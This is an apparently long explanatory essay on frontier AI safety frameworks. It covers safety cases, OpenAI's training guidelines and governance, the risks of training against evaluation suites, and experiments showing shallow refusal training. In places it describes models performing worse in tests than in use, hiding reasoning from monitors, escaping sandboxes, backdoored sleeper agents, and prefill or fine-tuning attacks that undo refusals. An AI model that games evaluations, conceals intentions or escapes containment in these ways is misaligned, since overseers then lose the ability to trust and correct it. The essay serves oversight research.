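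The safety case method comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using it for both developing and deploying AI systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has that ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The biology model has the ability and the person attempting harm would be a customer, so its developer would have to rely mainly on the argument about safeguards.

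A safety case still leaves someone to decide what "acceptably safe" means. It makes that decision easier to find and to dispute.

### Results before and after mitigation

Outsiders can judge a mitigation only if they know what the model could do without it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, therefore argues that companies should publish test results from both before and after mitigation. At the time, most published only one of the two. Anthropic reported tests of "low-refusal" versions of Claude, and Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safety measures in place, but OpenAI reported both for o1.

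To illustrate the argument, the researchers first asked four models questions about potentially dangerous chemistry that were mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
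| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Comparing the models' risks requires both knowledge scores and compliance rates. GPT-4o scored about the same as o1 on knowledge but complied with far more dangerous requests. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as often as o1, but a thief who removed the refusals would gain more from o1. Bowen and colleagues conclude that o1 might be safe to offer through a controlled service if OpenAI protects its weights, while GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards.

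These models are old, and the exercise is a demonstration rather than a safety assessment. The researchers had no access to models without mitigations, so they used chemistry questions in place of a real pre-mitigation test, which would include fine-tuning for misuse. They also chose arbitrary cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. With a knowledge cut-off of 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have counted as highly capable.

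A company might object that detailed scores would help attackers identify the model most worth breaking. Bowen and colleagues suggest a minimum disclosure that avoids most of this problem. Companies would disclose whether a model exceeds a dangerous capability threshold set in advance, and government institutes would get access to the unprotected model to check.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

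At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. If the group advises against a release and the leadership goes ahead anyway, the board is the only remaining check. In November 2026, OpenAI described the arrangement more loosely, saying that its judgements about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group.

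The advice also depends on who runs the tests. According to Goryachev, a blogger relaying a Financial Times report, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave the work to senior staff in other groups. The same tests may continue, but staff will probably find it harder to bring unwelcome results to the company's leaders when this is no longer one team's main job.

According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of 2025 policies, Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, while Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. DeepMind was also early to use safety cases. Its February 2025 framework allowed general release only after the appropriate company body found the safety case adequate.

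All of these bodies belong to the companies whose products they assess. That is normal in business, but banks and airlines usually also have a risk officer or internal auditors who are somewhat independent of the people who want to go ahead. Stelling and colleagues looked for such roles in twelve developers' frameworks. Only Anthropic's described a position like an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

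### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, while its most capable models were on hold, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in training. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation in place before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star".

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines in detail, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds some of the technical measures. The argument has to cover three layers of protection.

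| Layer | What the developer has to show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Training does not reward misbehaviour | Automated and manual reviews of training data, repairs to flawed tasks, records of how often the model recognises a test |
| Containment | The model cannot get out of its sandbox or the systems around it | Repeated attacks on those systems using partly trained versions of the model |
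| Monitoring | Someone will notice misbehaviour and stop it in time | High detection rates for known kinds of misbehaviour, deadlines for answering alerts |

The evidence on alignment starts with the training tasks. If a model can get a high score on a programming task by altering the test instead of fixing the program, training will teach it to alter tests. OpenAI wants AI agents and people to find and repair such tasks, and automated graders to penalise models that exploit them. The graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model scored on its reasoning could learn to hide its intentions from the monitors that read it. OpenAI also proposes limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and would stop work if a model exceeded them.

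For containment, staff would attack the sandbox and every service the model could access, including the store of saved web pages. They would also keep agent records that nobody can alter, so investigators can later reconstruct what happened. For monitoring, a priority alert goes to a person on call. If nobody acknowledges it within the time limit, the affected run pauses automatically.

Bu describes the documentation as a condition for starting or continuing a run, while OpenAI's text refers only to continuing one. Some training has to come first, because staff need partly trained versions of the model to attack the containment. A safety case can therefore stop a run from going further, but it cannot be complete before the run begins. The Indian Express notes OpenAI's caveat that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining or deployment.

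Once the team has written its case, another employee writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in it and gives an independent view of the risk, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. This is stricter than version 2, in which the leadership can reject the advisory group's advice. The research leader may be responsible for the run and want it to go ahead, but this conflict of interest does less harm when the other two can each stop the run.

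The leaders in charge of a run are also accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and both count in their performance reviews. The board's safety committee can read the case, and auditors should get enough access to verify it. If someone finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every affected run immediately. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the company should be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model's output, for instance to grade other models, and undo the effects.

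In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thinks full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of current practice. But he doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on lists of known risks. He wants the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes. He also wants blocked escape attempts to count as incidents. A developer that investigated only successful escapes would learn much less about what its models attempt.

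### The first two months

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after it published the guidelines. It was still putting them into practice, so the restart does not show that OpenAI had completed a safety case first. By 18 November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and that the new requirements were slowing its releases. It relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system controls as the model gains wider access.

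One of the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood Research reported in October could have left hundreds of agents' actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A safety case that relied on this monitoring would have been wrong about it.

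On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement the safety cases. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months assessing the claims that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion. The last claim supports the two before it, because clean test results and clean records are much weaker evidence if a model can plan subversion without leaving visible traces.

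Apollo can publish its findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

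### Doubts about safety cases

The engineering methods behind safety cases may not transfer well to AI. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that an engineer first draws a boundary around the system and assesses everything inside it. If the boundary is too narrow, the assessment misses some risks. OpenAI's containment had this kind of weakness, because the logging and authentication services around the sandbox also had flaws. Engineers also usually assess a product in its intended use and under the conditions they designed it for, rather than against deliberate misuse. But some users try to misuse frontier models, and a model may itself search for conditions that its developers never planned for.

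Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises proposals under which a company must convince outside auditors before it deploys a model, and must halt development if it fails. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let progress continue, and companies would carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

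He also objects that a check on deployment comes too late, and compares it to braking only at the edge of a cliff. A thief could steal the method for making a model even if the company never deploys it. OpenAI's guidelines partly avoid the objection about timing because they apply during training. But their containment section deals mainly with models escaping rather than with espionage, so the objection about theft still applies. OpenAI's auditors also have no power to stop a training run.

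Westover prefers rules that do not depend on assessing each model, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research. Such a rule is easy to check, but it would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones. He concedes that judging each activity on its merits would be better if people could agree on how to do it. His argument supports acting before good safety cases are available more strongly than it supports abandoning safety cases, since a developer who tries and fails to explain why a run is safe still learns something.

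### What reviewers of the frameworks found missing

Stelling and colleagues, writing for SaferAI, graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

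Their criteria for mitigations cover "containment measures" against theft or a model's escape, "deployment measures" against misuse, and "assurance processes", such as safety cases, for when the other measures are not enough. Developers should specify these in advance and keep checking that they work. Each level of danger should have a matching level of protection, and both should be measurable. A hypothetical rule might require a model's safeguards to withstand 100 hours of expert attack if the model lets 20% of novices complete a certain laboratory task. The developer would also have to explain why 100 hours is enough to keep the remaining risk below a stated limit, and pause if it could not meet the requirement.

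OpenAI sets no number for how much protection would "sufficiently minimize" risk, which is not unusual among developers. The median score for treating risks was 21%, and every company assessed scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

The scores measure whether a commitment appears in the text, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. One of the reviewers, Siméon Campos, also helped write the scheme they took their criteria from. The comparison between companies is therefore more useful than the comparison with aviation. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, and writing such a framework would require no new science.

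Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, analysed the wording of version 2 using affordance theory, which studies what an object allows, encourages or forces people to do. They compared the framework's coverage with a Massachusetts Institute of Technology catalogue of AI risks and found that it calls for testing of only a small minority of them. In their reading, the framework encourages the deployment of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm and allows OpenAI's chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

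OpenAI wrote the framework for severe harms, which makes the small share of risks less surprising. Version 2 also has no Medium level, so the second finding presumably concerns models below High. The third finding is more serious, because the leadership can reject any recommendation and the text therefore does not guarantee any particular safeguard. However, this does not mean that OpenAI will reject them. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over deceptive behaviour that none of version 2's capability thresholds describes.

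Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a broader criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They argue that developers list the dangers they can foresee, guard against those, and treat the list as complete. They say a proper framework would estimate the total risk, including the chance that the company overlooked a dangerous ability or failed to detect one, and would halt the work if that risk exceeded the expected benefits. The three are writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligent AI, but they don't speak for it in this paper. They reviewed the Beta version of OpenAI's framework rather than version 2.

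Collman and colleagues compare addressing only known risks to crossing a minefield, where avoiding the mines you have detected is not enough. Tests show the least a model can do, because someone may later get more out of it with better prompts or fine-tuning. Yet the frameworks often treat a low score as proof that the ability is absent. Collman and colleagues illustrate this by adding words to the companies' sentences, so that DeepMind's mitigations for models that "pose" severe risks become mitigations for models that "we assess to" pose them. They also note that Anthropic promised a compelling case that it had left out no substantial threat, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not understand persuasion well enough.

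The Hugging Face break-in supports them, because OpenAI had trusted a sandbox that failed. They also claim that safeguards against jailbreaks fail within minutes or days, and that there is no principled reason to expect improvement. That claim looks weaker now that the UK institute has found jailbreaks for biological misuse much harder to find than before, although it still broke every system it tested.

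Collman and colleagues want companies to publish probabilities even if these are guesses, as NASA does for catastrophic failures. A guess can look more exact than it is, and a company could choose one that suits it. But critics can challenge a published figure of one in 10,000, and would notice if it became one in 100 the following year. Nobody can tell whether a company has similarly loosened what it means by "sufficiently".

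### The case for flexible wording

Developers have reasons to avoid precise rules. They are writing about abilities that no model yet has, and a rule fixed too early may forbid a good measure or permit a bad one. For example, the Beta's test scores could not reflect the benefit of admitting only vetted users. OpenAI similarly argues that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings "emergent complexity". Flexible wording also lets a company be stricter than its written thresholds, as OpenAI was with GPT-6.1 Astra.

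Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be pragmatic and that low scores may be natural in a young field. But uncertainty about future models does not explain all the vagueness they found. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear who would make the final decision. A company can name the person who can stop a training run without understanding future AI. The gap between the best existing commitments and the median was widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. Companies could also remain free to revise their rules but publish the reason for every change, which would help outsiders tell whether the change corrected a rule or weakened it.

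### What the law requires

Two laws now refer to these frameworks. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage risk, including the risk from models used internally. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

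OpenAI responded to these requirements with its Frontier Governance Framework, which describes how it assesses and mitigates risks from cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The framework also covers security, incident response and the use of outside experts. It includes manipulation even though OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. For models used inside the company, it applies only in some cases, and only to risks from models that get around oversight.

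California's fine could also discourage clear promises. If a developer commits to safeguards that withstand 100 hours of expert attack and they fail after 60, a court could establish that it broke its commitment, whereas a commitment to "appropriate" safeguards can hardly be broken. The maximum fine for one violation is small, at about 1.3% of the $78 million that RAND cites as the cost of training GPT-4.

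## Why training against the evaluation suite can do harm

A developer that needs a certain test score to release a model may train the model to get that score. This can raise the score without making the model any less dangerous.

### A comment on LessWrong

Zach Stein-Perlman summarised the Beta on LessWrong in *OpenAI Preparedness framework* on 18 December 2023, the day OpenAI published it. A commenter asked whether OpenAI had said what its "mitigations" would be. The commenter worried that staff would find a dangerous behaviour with the tests, then make "gradient updates" (small adjustments to the weights) against the same tests until the behaviour disappeared. The commenter thought that a plan relying on this, or on any other shallow fix applied only "until the red light stops blinking", would be "probably net-harmful relative to just not pretending to have a safety plan".

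The reader's claim is conditional. It did not accuse OpenAI of planning to do this, and the reader would have welcomed a plan that required full mechanistic understanding of the problem. Another commenter replied with a list of the three families of mitigation and noted that OpenAI would largely decide for itself whether its safety techniques had worked, but still considered the Beta fairly reasonable.

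### From the test to the release decision

A test covers only a sample of a larger problem. OpenAI can't ask a model every question whose answer might help someone make a biological weapon, so it asks some of them and treats the answers as evidence of how the model would respond to the rest.

Training on those questions can change the answers without changing much else. Each update rewards a better test result, and a model might achieve that by losing the dangerous knowledge, for example, or by learning to refuse anything that looks like a test question. The second change may be easier to produce. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, finds support in selected models for the hypothesis that some late training alters refusals more readily than knowledge, but not enough to conclude that late training changes only refusals.

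After a developer trains a model to pass a test, a pass mainly shows that the training worked on that test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

Under the Beta, this score determined whether OpenAI could release a model or train it further. Both rules still applied in February 2025, according to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). A misleading pass could therefore lead OpenAI to release a model.

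The rule for asset protection was less exposed to this problem because it used the pre-mitigation score, which trained refusals do not lower.

### The model that won't discuss politics

The Beta contains a sample scorecard for an imaginary model. Before mitigation, the model's political articles and long political conversations both change people's minds more than articles by human writers do. After mitigation, this advantage is gone and the model's persuasion score falls from Medium to Low. OpenAI did not specify the mitigation.

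In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz pointed out that the model might refuse political requests, which would lower its score. He added that "one can be dangerously persuaded of many other things", and the model could still persuade someone to make a bad investment or reveal a password.

He suggested measuring the model's ability to persuade with plainly harmless requests, which it would have no reason to refuse. A test made up of political requests may measure only its willingness. If the model can persuade people to keep a gratitude journal or drink more water, he would not count on it being unable to sell them branded thank-you cards or Coca-Cola.

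The scorecard's drop from Medium to Low makes no practical difference, since OpenAI could have released the model at either level. But if a model were rated High, the same refusals would lower its rating to Medium and allow its release.

Mowshowitz had similar doubts about autonomy. Before mitigation, the hypothetical model can buy server space with the help of extra software, but afterwards it cannot. He wondered what mitigation could prevent this even if the software around the model improved. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, but a model could pass hacking or biology tests in the same way if the tests cover only a few kinds of request.

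### SaferAI's naive method

A developer can get a misleading pass without training on any test question. In its comments on the Beta, SaferAI described a "naive method" in which the developer tests a model during training and, if it has crossed a threshold, goes back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from earlier in the run. The developer then changes something, such as the mix of training data, and resumes training, repeating the process until the model stays below the threshold.

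SaferAI expected this to produce shallow changes. A model would probably reach High or Critical only late in training, when its underlying abilities are hard to change. Restarting from a recent checkpoint would leave most of those abilities in place.

The method may also leave a model just below every threshold, because the developer has no reason to do more than the rule requires. Mowshowitz put the levels on a scale where Medium is 2 and High is 3, and worried about models that score 2.9. The Beta rated each category separately, so a model with 2.9 in all four would count as Medium, while one with 3.1 in hacking and 1 in everything else would count as High. SaferAI thought the first model might well be more dangerous. It could, for instance, trick an employee into revealing a password when its hacking skills fell short.

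A safety margin would help with this problem if it were large enough. Stein-Perlman praised Anthropic for designing its tests to trigger slightly below the level of ability it was worried about, and noted that OpenAI had no real equivalent. A margin that small doesn't protect against a model that scores far below its real ability.

SaferAI's most serious concern was that the method might favour models that perform worse in tests than in actual use. A developer wants a model that is useful and stays below the thresholds. If a change in the data really removes the model's ability to find software flaws, it may also make the model a worse programmer, and the developer may reject that version. A version that programs well for customers but badly in the tests meets both requirements. After enough rounds, the developer could end up with such a model without anyone intending it. In the worst case,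 the model would be deceptively aligned, meaning it behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal.

This worst case is speculative, since it requires a model that can distinguish tests from real use. But repeated testing can produce misleading passes even if the model can't make that distinction. Suppose each small change gives a dangerous model an independent 10% chance of passing, without changing how dangerous it is. The model is more likely than not to pass at least once in seven rounds of testing, and has a 90% chance of doing so in 22. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the general problem adaptive overfitting, in which a test influences a model through the decisions developers make after seeing the results.

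Training against the evaluation suite can also weaken asset protection. It changes the model before the developer adds refusals, so it can lower the pre-mitigation score that determines the level of security.

SaferAI proposed two alternatives, both of which needed more research. One was machine unlearning, which tries to remove a dangerous ability from a trained model by means other than further training. The other, which SaferAI tentatively preferred, was to use smaller models to predict when a large one would become dangerous, so that the developer could build in mitigations from the start of the final training run. However, if the prediction is of a score on a known test, a developer could still design the run around that test.

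### How much a pass tells us

Training against a test can destroy information that its results would otherwise provide. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test fails 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. Then 50 dangerous and 475 safe models pass. If the developer has done nothing to influence the result, a model that passes has a 50 in 525, or 9.5%, chance of being dangerous.

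Now suppose the developer trains each of the 475 failing models until it passes. The training repairs 20% of the 450 dangerous ones, or 90 models, and only hides the problem in the other 360. All 1,000 models now pass, but 410 of them are dangerous, so a model that passes has a 41% chance of being dangerous.

The result depends on how often the training actually repairs a model. The table assumes that training does not damage the 25 safe models that the evaluation wrongly failed.

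| Dangerous models truly repaired | Chance of danger after any pass | Chance of danger if the model first failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 41% | 76% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 47% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 0% |

The training must therefore repair about 90% of the dangerous models for a pass to be as strong evidence of safety as it was before. A developer can't use the original test to estimate what share the training repairs, because repaired and unrepaired models both pass it.

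The last column also shows why a developer should disclose whether a model failed at first. With a 20% repair rate, a model that passed without special training still has a 9.5% chance of being dangerous, compared with 76% for one that failed and was then trained to pass. The overall figure of 41% combines these two groups. Bowen and colleagues propose publishing results from before and after mitigation, which would let outsiders see which group a model belongs to.

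Matt MacDermott makes a similar argument with more pessimistic numbers in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. He supposes that only 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned model, that a test gives the right answer 90% of the time, and that a tiny change to the weights can make any misaligned model pass. If the developer trains against the test, the chance that the resulting model is aligned probably stays at 10%. If the developer instead saves the test until the end, discards every model that fails, and tries another method, the chance rises to 50%.

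MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give £1 million to a French speaker. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate a sentence. The first person who succeeds probably speaks French. Bob puts the same sentence on a poster and offers the money to anyone who can go to the next corner and say it in French. The first passer-by can look up the translation, so Bob learns nothing about whether that person speaks French.

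Discarding models is expensive, though. In MacDermott's example only 18% of models pass, so a developer would need about 5.6 attempts on average. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* uses a price of $10 billion for a large training run, which would bring the total to about $56 billion. The attempts may also be less independent than the example assumes. One of MacDermott's commenters notes that alignment may be hard enough that hardly any of the methods work, in which case several failures in a row are a reason to expect another. MacDermott agrees that saving the test for the end helps only if some of the methods work and others don't.

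### Is it worse than having no plan?

Whether training against the tests is "net-harmful" depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. The next table compares four policies for the same 1,000 models, with a repair rate of 20%.

| Policy | Dangerous models released | Safe models released |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything without testing | 500 | 500 |
| Train failing models until they pass, then release everything | 410 | 590 |
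| Release only models that pass without such training | 50 | 475 |
| Release nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training against the test is better than releasing every model without testing, because it repairs 90 dangerous models. But it is much worse than withholding the models that fail, because it puts 360 more dangerous models and 115 more safe ones into use.

The commenter compared the plan with "not pretending" to have one. A company without a plan might release everything anyway, in which case even a poor plan would be an improvement. The plan would do net harm only if it made people less careful.

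Boards, regulators or customers would not have to become much less careful to cancel the benefit of the 90 repairs. If they would have blocked more than 18% of releases without a plan, not knowing which models were dangerous, then fewer than 410 dangerous models would have been released. This would also have kept many safe models off the market, so it would not necessarily be better overall. Alternatively, suppose all the models are released either way, but customers monitor a model less closely after it passes. If each dangerous model then does at least 22% more harm, the benefit of the repairs is gone.

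The training itself could do some of the damage. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a formal result by Skalse and colleagues (2022) that optimising a stand-in for a goal can make the true outcome worse unless strong conditions hold. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training can leave a model less safe than before. In the example, though, developers retrain only 25 safe models, and even if all of them became dangerous, the total would be 435, still below 500. The training alone would do net harm only if it made the dangerous models worse, perhaps by teaching them to hide behaviour that used to be obvious.

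The commenter's claim is therefore possible but unproven, because nobody has measured how much a published framework changes people's behaviour. The discussion on LessWrong offers a little evidence against it. Stein-Perlman withdrew most of his praise for the Beta a day later because he thought its thresholds were far too high, but he still preferred it to having no such policy. Another participant expected the name "preparedness framework" to make policymakers ask what OpenAI was preparing for. If so, the document may have made people more alert, though a published score of Medium for a particular model could still reassure them too much.

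### When training on a test makes sense

A complete ban on training against imperfect measures would rule out most of the training that makes models behave well. Developers usually ask people or other models to rate a model's answers, then train it to get better ratings. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a survey of arguments on both sides, quotes the researcher Neel Nanda's point that all model training optimises some stand-in for the behaviour we want. The survey tentatively favours using some of these measures in training and keeping others for evaluation, because a measure is more useful for evaluation if it has not been used in training.

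*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, explains the trade-off in terms of odds. In the example with 1,000 models, the odds that a model is safe start at 1 to 1. A safe model is 9.5 times as likely as a dangerous one to pass the untouched test (95% against 10%), so a pass raises the odds to 9.5 to 1. If the developer trains every model to pass, the result no longer affects the odds, and the 90 repairs raise them to only 590 to 410, or about 1.4 to 1. Training on the test gives better odds than withholding failed models only if it makes the models safer by more than it weakens the test.

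That could happen if the training works early, before a model's tendencies are fixed and before it can fake a good answer. The reply also argues that a developer with a good test and money for several attempts should use the failures to learn which training methods are bad, not only to reject individual models.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on examples close to a test mostly improved the result on that test, while teaching Claude broader principles also improved its behaviour elsewhere. Developers therefore can't tell from a better test result alone whether a model's behaviour has also improved outside the test, and need another way to check.

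### Keeping some tests back

A held-out evaluation tests a model on items and a type of situation that played no part in training it or choosing the fix. It can distinguish models that training has repaired from those that have only learned to pass the tests they were trained on.

Suppose the developer gives a new test to the 1,000 retrained models, 410 of which are dangerous. The test again fails 5% of the safe models. How strongly a pass indicates that a model is safe depends on how many of the 410 dangerous models the test detects.

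| Dangerous models the new test detects | Chance of danger after passing it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 10% | 40% |

If a new test is too similar to the old one, it will probably detect few of the models that have only learned to pass the old one. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a program that learns to recognise forks. Photographs of the same forks from new angles hardly test whether it has learned what a fork is, and a new fork of a similar design is only a slightly harder test. Asking the persuasive model about a different election would be like showing the program another photograph of the same fork. The gratitude journal would be a better test, because a model that has only learned to refuse political requests would still try to persuade people to keep one.

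Anthropic describes a study that divides its tests in this way. Each alignment problem has one set of benchmarks for improving the model, a held-out set, and a third set for measuring the model's capabilities. The first set contains three to five benchmarks from different sources, so a fix that works on all of them is less likely to exploit a weakness in one.

A held-out test also loses its value if the developer starts training on it. Suppose the new test detects 90% of the 410 dangerous models, and the developer again trains the models that fail until they pass, which makes 20% of them safe. About 336 dangerous models remain, so the chance that a deployed model is dangerous falls from 41% to 34%. If the developer had withheld the models that failed instead, the chance would have fallen to 7%.

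Even without such training, a held-out test becomes less reliable as developers use its results to choose between models. A Redwood Research article co-written by Westover and Khandelwal suggests that developers may be able to apply only a limited amount of this selection pressure to any set of measures before the measures start to miss problems. It compares this to training a language model against a fixed scoring system, where the model eventually learns to fill its text with high-scoring words such as "wedding" and "family". Keeping test questions private and replacing them regularly slows this loss of reliability, but new kinds of situation are harder to invent than new questions.

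Tests by expert attackers avoid part of this problem, because attackers can change their approach when an old one stops working. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that if such attackers can't find a problem, this is good evidence the deployment is safe, even if the mitigations look improvised. That evidence is stronger when the attackers are more skilled and have more time.

### What the Beta said about mitigations

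OpenAI never wrote that it would train models on its evaluation suite. The Beta's examples of mitigations were compartmentalisation, access for trusted users only, trained refusals, the removal of some training data, and warnings to distribution partners. Only some of these change the model, and the commenter's criticism applies most clearly to refusals. Another participant on LessWrong pointed out that removing biology texts before training may change the model more deeply than refusals do. A very capable model might still infer some of the missing information from related material.

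The Beta also contained some protection against shallow fixes. OpenAI promised to keep improving its tests and to look for the "worst known case" after mitigation as well as before. A shallow fix would probably fail if testers used new prompts or fine-tuning to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI also planned audits by independent experts, who could review its methods or reproduce its results, though an auditor who only repeated the same tests would get the same misleading pass.

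However, the Beta did not prevent OpenAI from training against its tests or require it to explain how a model had passed them. The framework therefore depended on the company "honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics", as Mowshowitz put it. Version 2 removed the post-mitigation score and with it the incentive to reach a particular level. But test results can still serve as evidence that a safeguard works, and they would be just as misleading if staff had trained the model on those tests. OpenAI could reduce this risk without waiting for better science by keeping some evaluations out of training and reporting each model's first result on them.

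## What experiments show about shallow and deeper fixes

To check whether training has repaired a model or only taught it to pass a test, researchers can change something the training did not cover. They can write the start of the model's reply, briefly retrain the model on other text, or give it a different kind of task.

### The opening words of a reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied what safety training changed in two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Each model has a base version, which has learned to predict text, and a chat version, which has also had safety training. The researchers gave both versions 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

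The base version of Llama gave a harmful answer 68.6% of the time. Starting its reply with the words "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate to 2.1%. The same opening cut Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. These base models had not been trained to refuse anything, and had only learned from ordinary text that someone who opens with such an apology rarely goes on to help.

Training can therefore make a model look almost perfectly safe by teaching it to open with a refusal. Each chat model began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" in more than 96% of cases. To check for deeper changes, the researchers compared the probabilities that the base and chat versions gave to each successive token of a harmful answer. They differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat models went from almost never giving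 harmful answers to doing so more than half the time. Fine-tuning also made harmful answers much more common. Six updates on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

This happens because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never writes the rest of a harmful answer, so training rarely corrects that part. Qi and colleagues proposed adding training examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. These examples made the models more resistant to several common attacks.

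Later work has extended the effect of safety training further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. However, the test responses were of the same kind as the training data, so the result does not establish that the method works on new kinds of request. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models have an internal signal of harmfulness that becomes clearer as a harmful reply continues. A model may therefore have the information it needs to stop even after its opening refusal has failed.

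The 2024 experiments used small models from that time, and hosted models now usually have classifiers that can catch what the model fails to refuse. The experiments are still a good example of a fix that passes the usual test but fails a slightly different one.

Making refusals last longer also does not remove the cause of bad behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave harmfully when a particular trigger appeared and normally otherwise. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the harmful behaviour survived several kinds of standard safety training, some of which made the models look safe without removing it. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the study shows that safety training can fail to remove it, but not how often such behaviour arises by itself.

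Persistence can also help developers. *ClawSafety* (2026) summarises Plaut (2026), who found that the effects of safety training in AI agents persisted through later training meant to make them more helpful.

### Knowledge that comes back

Machine unlearning, one of the alternatives SaferAI proposed, is meant to remove information from a trained model, such as useful details about a pathogen, so that the model cannot reveal it from memory however someone phrases the request. Most methods adjust the weights to make the model worse at producing a chosen set of texts, called the forget set, while keeping its other outputs roughly the same.

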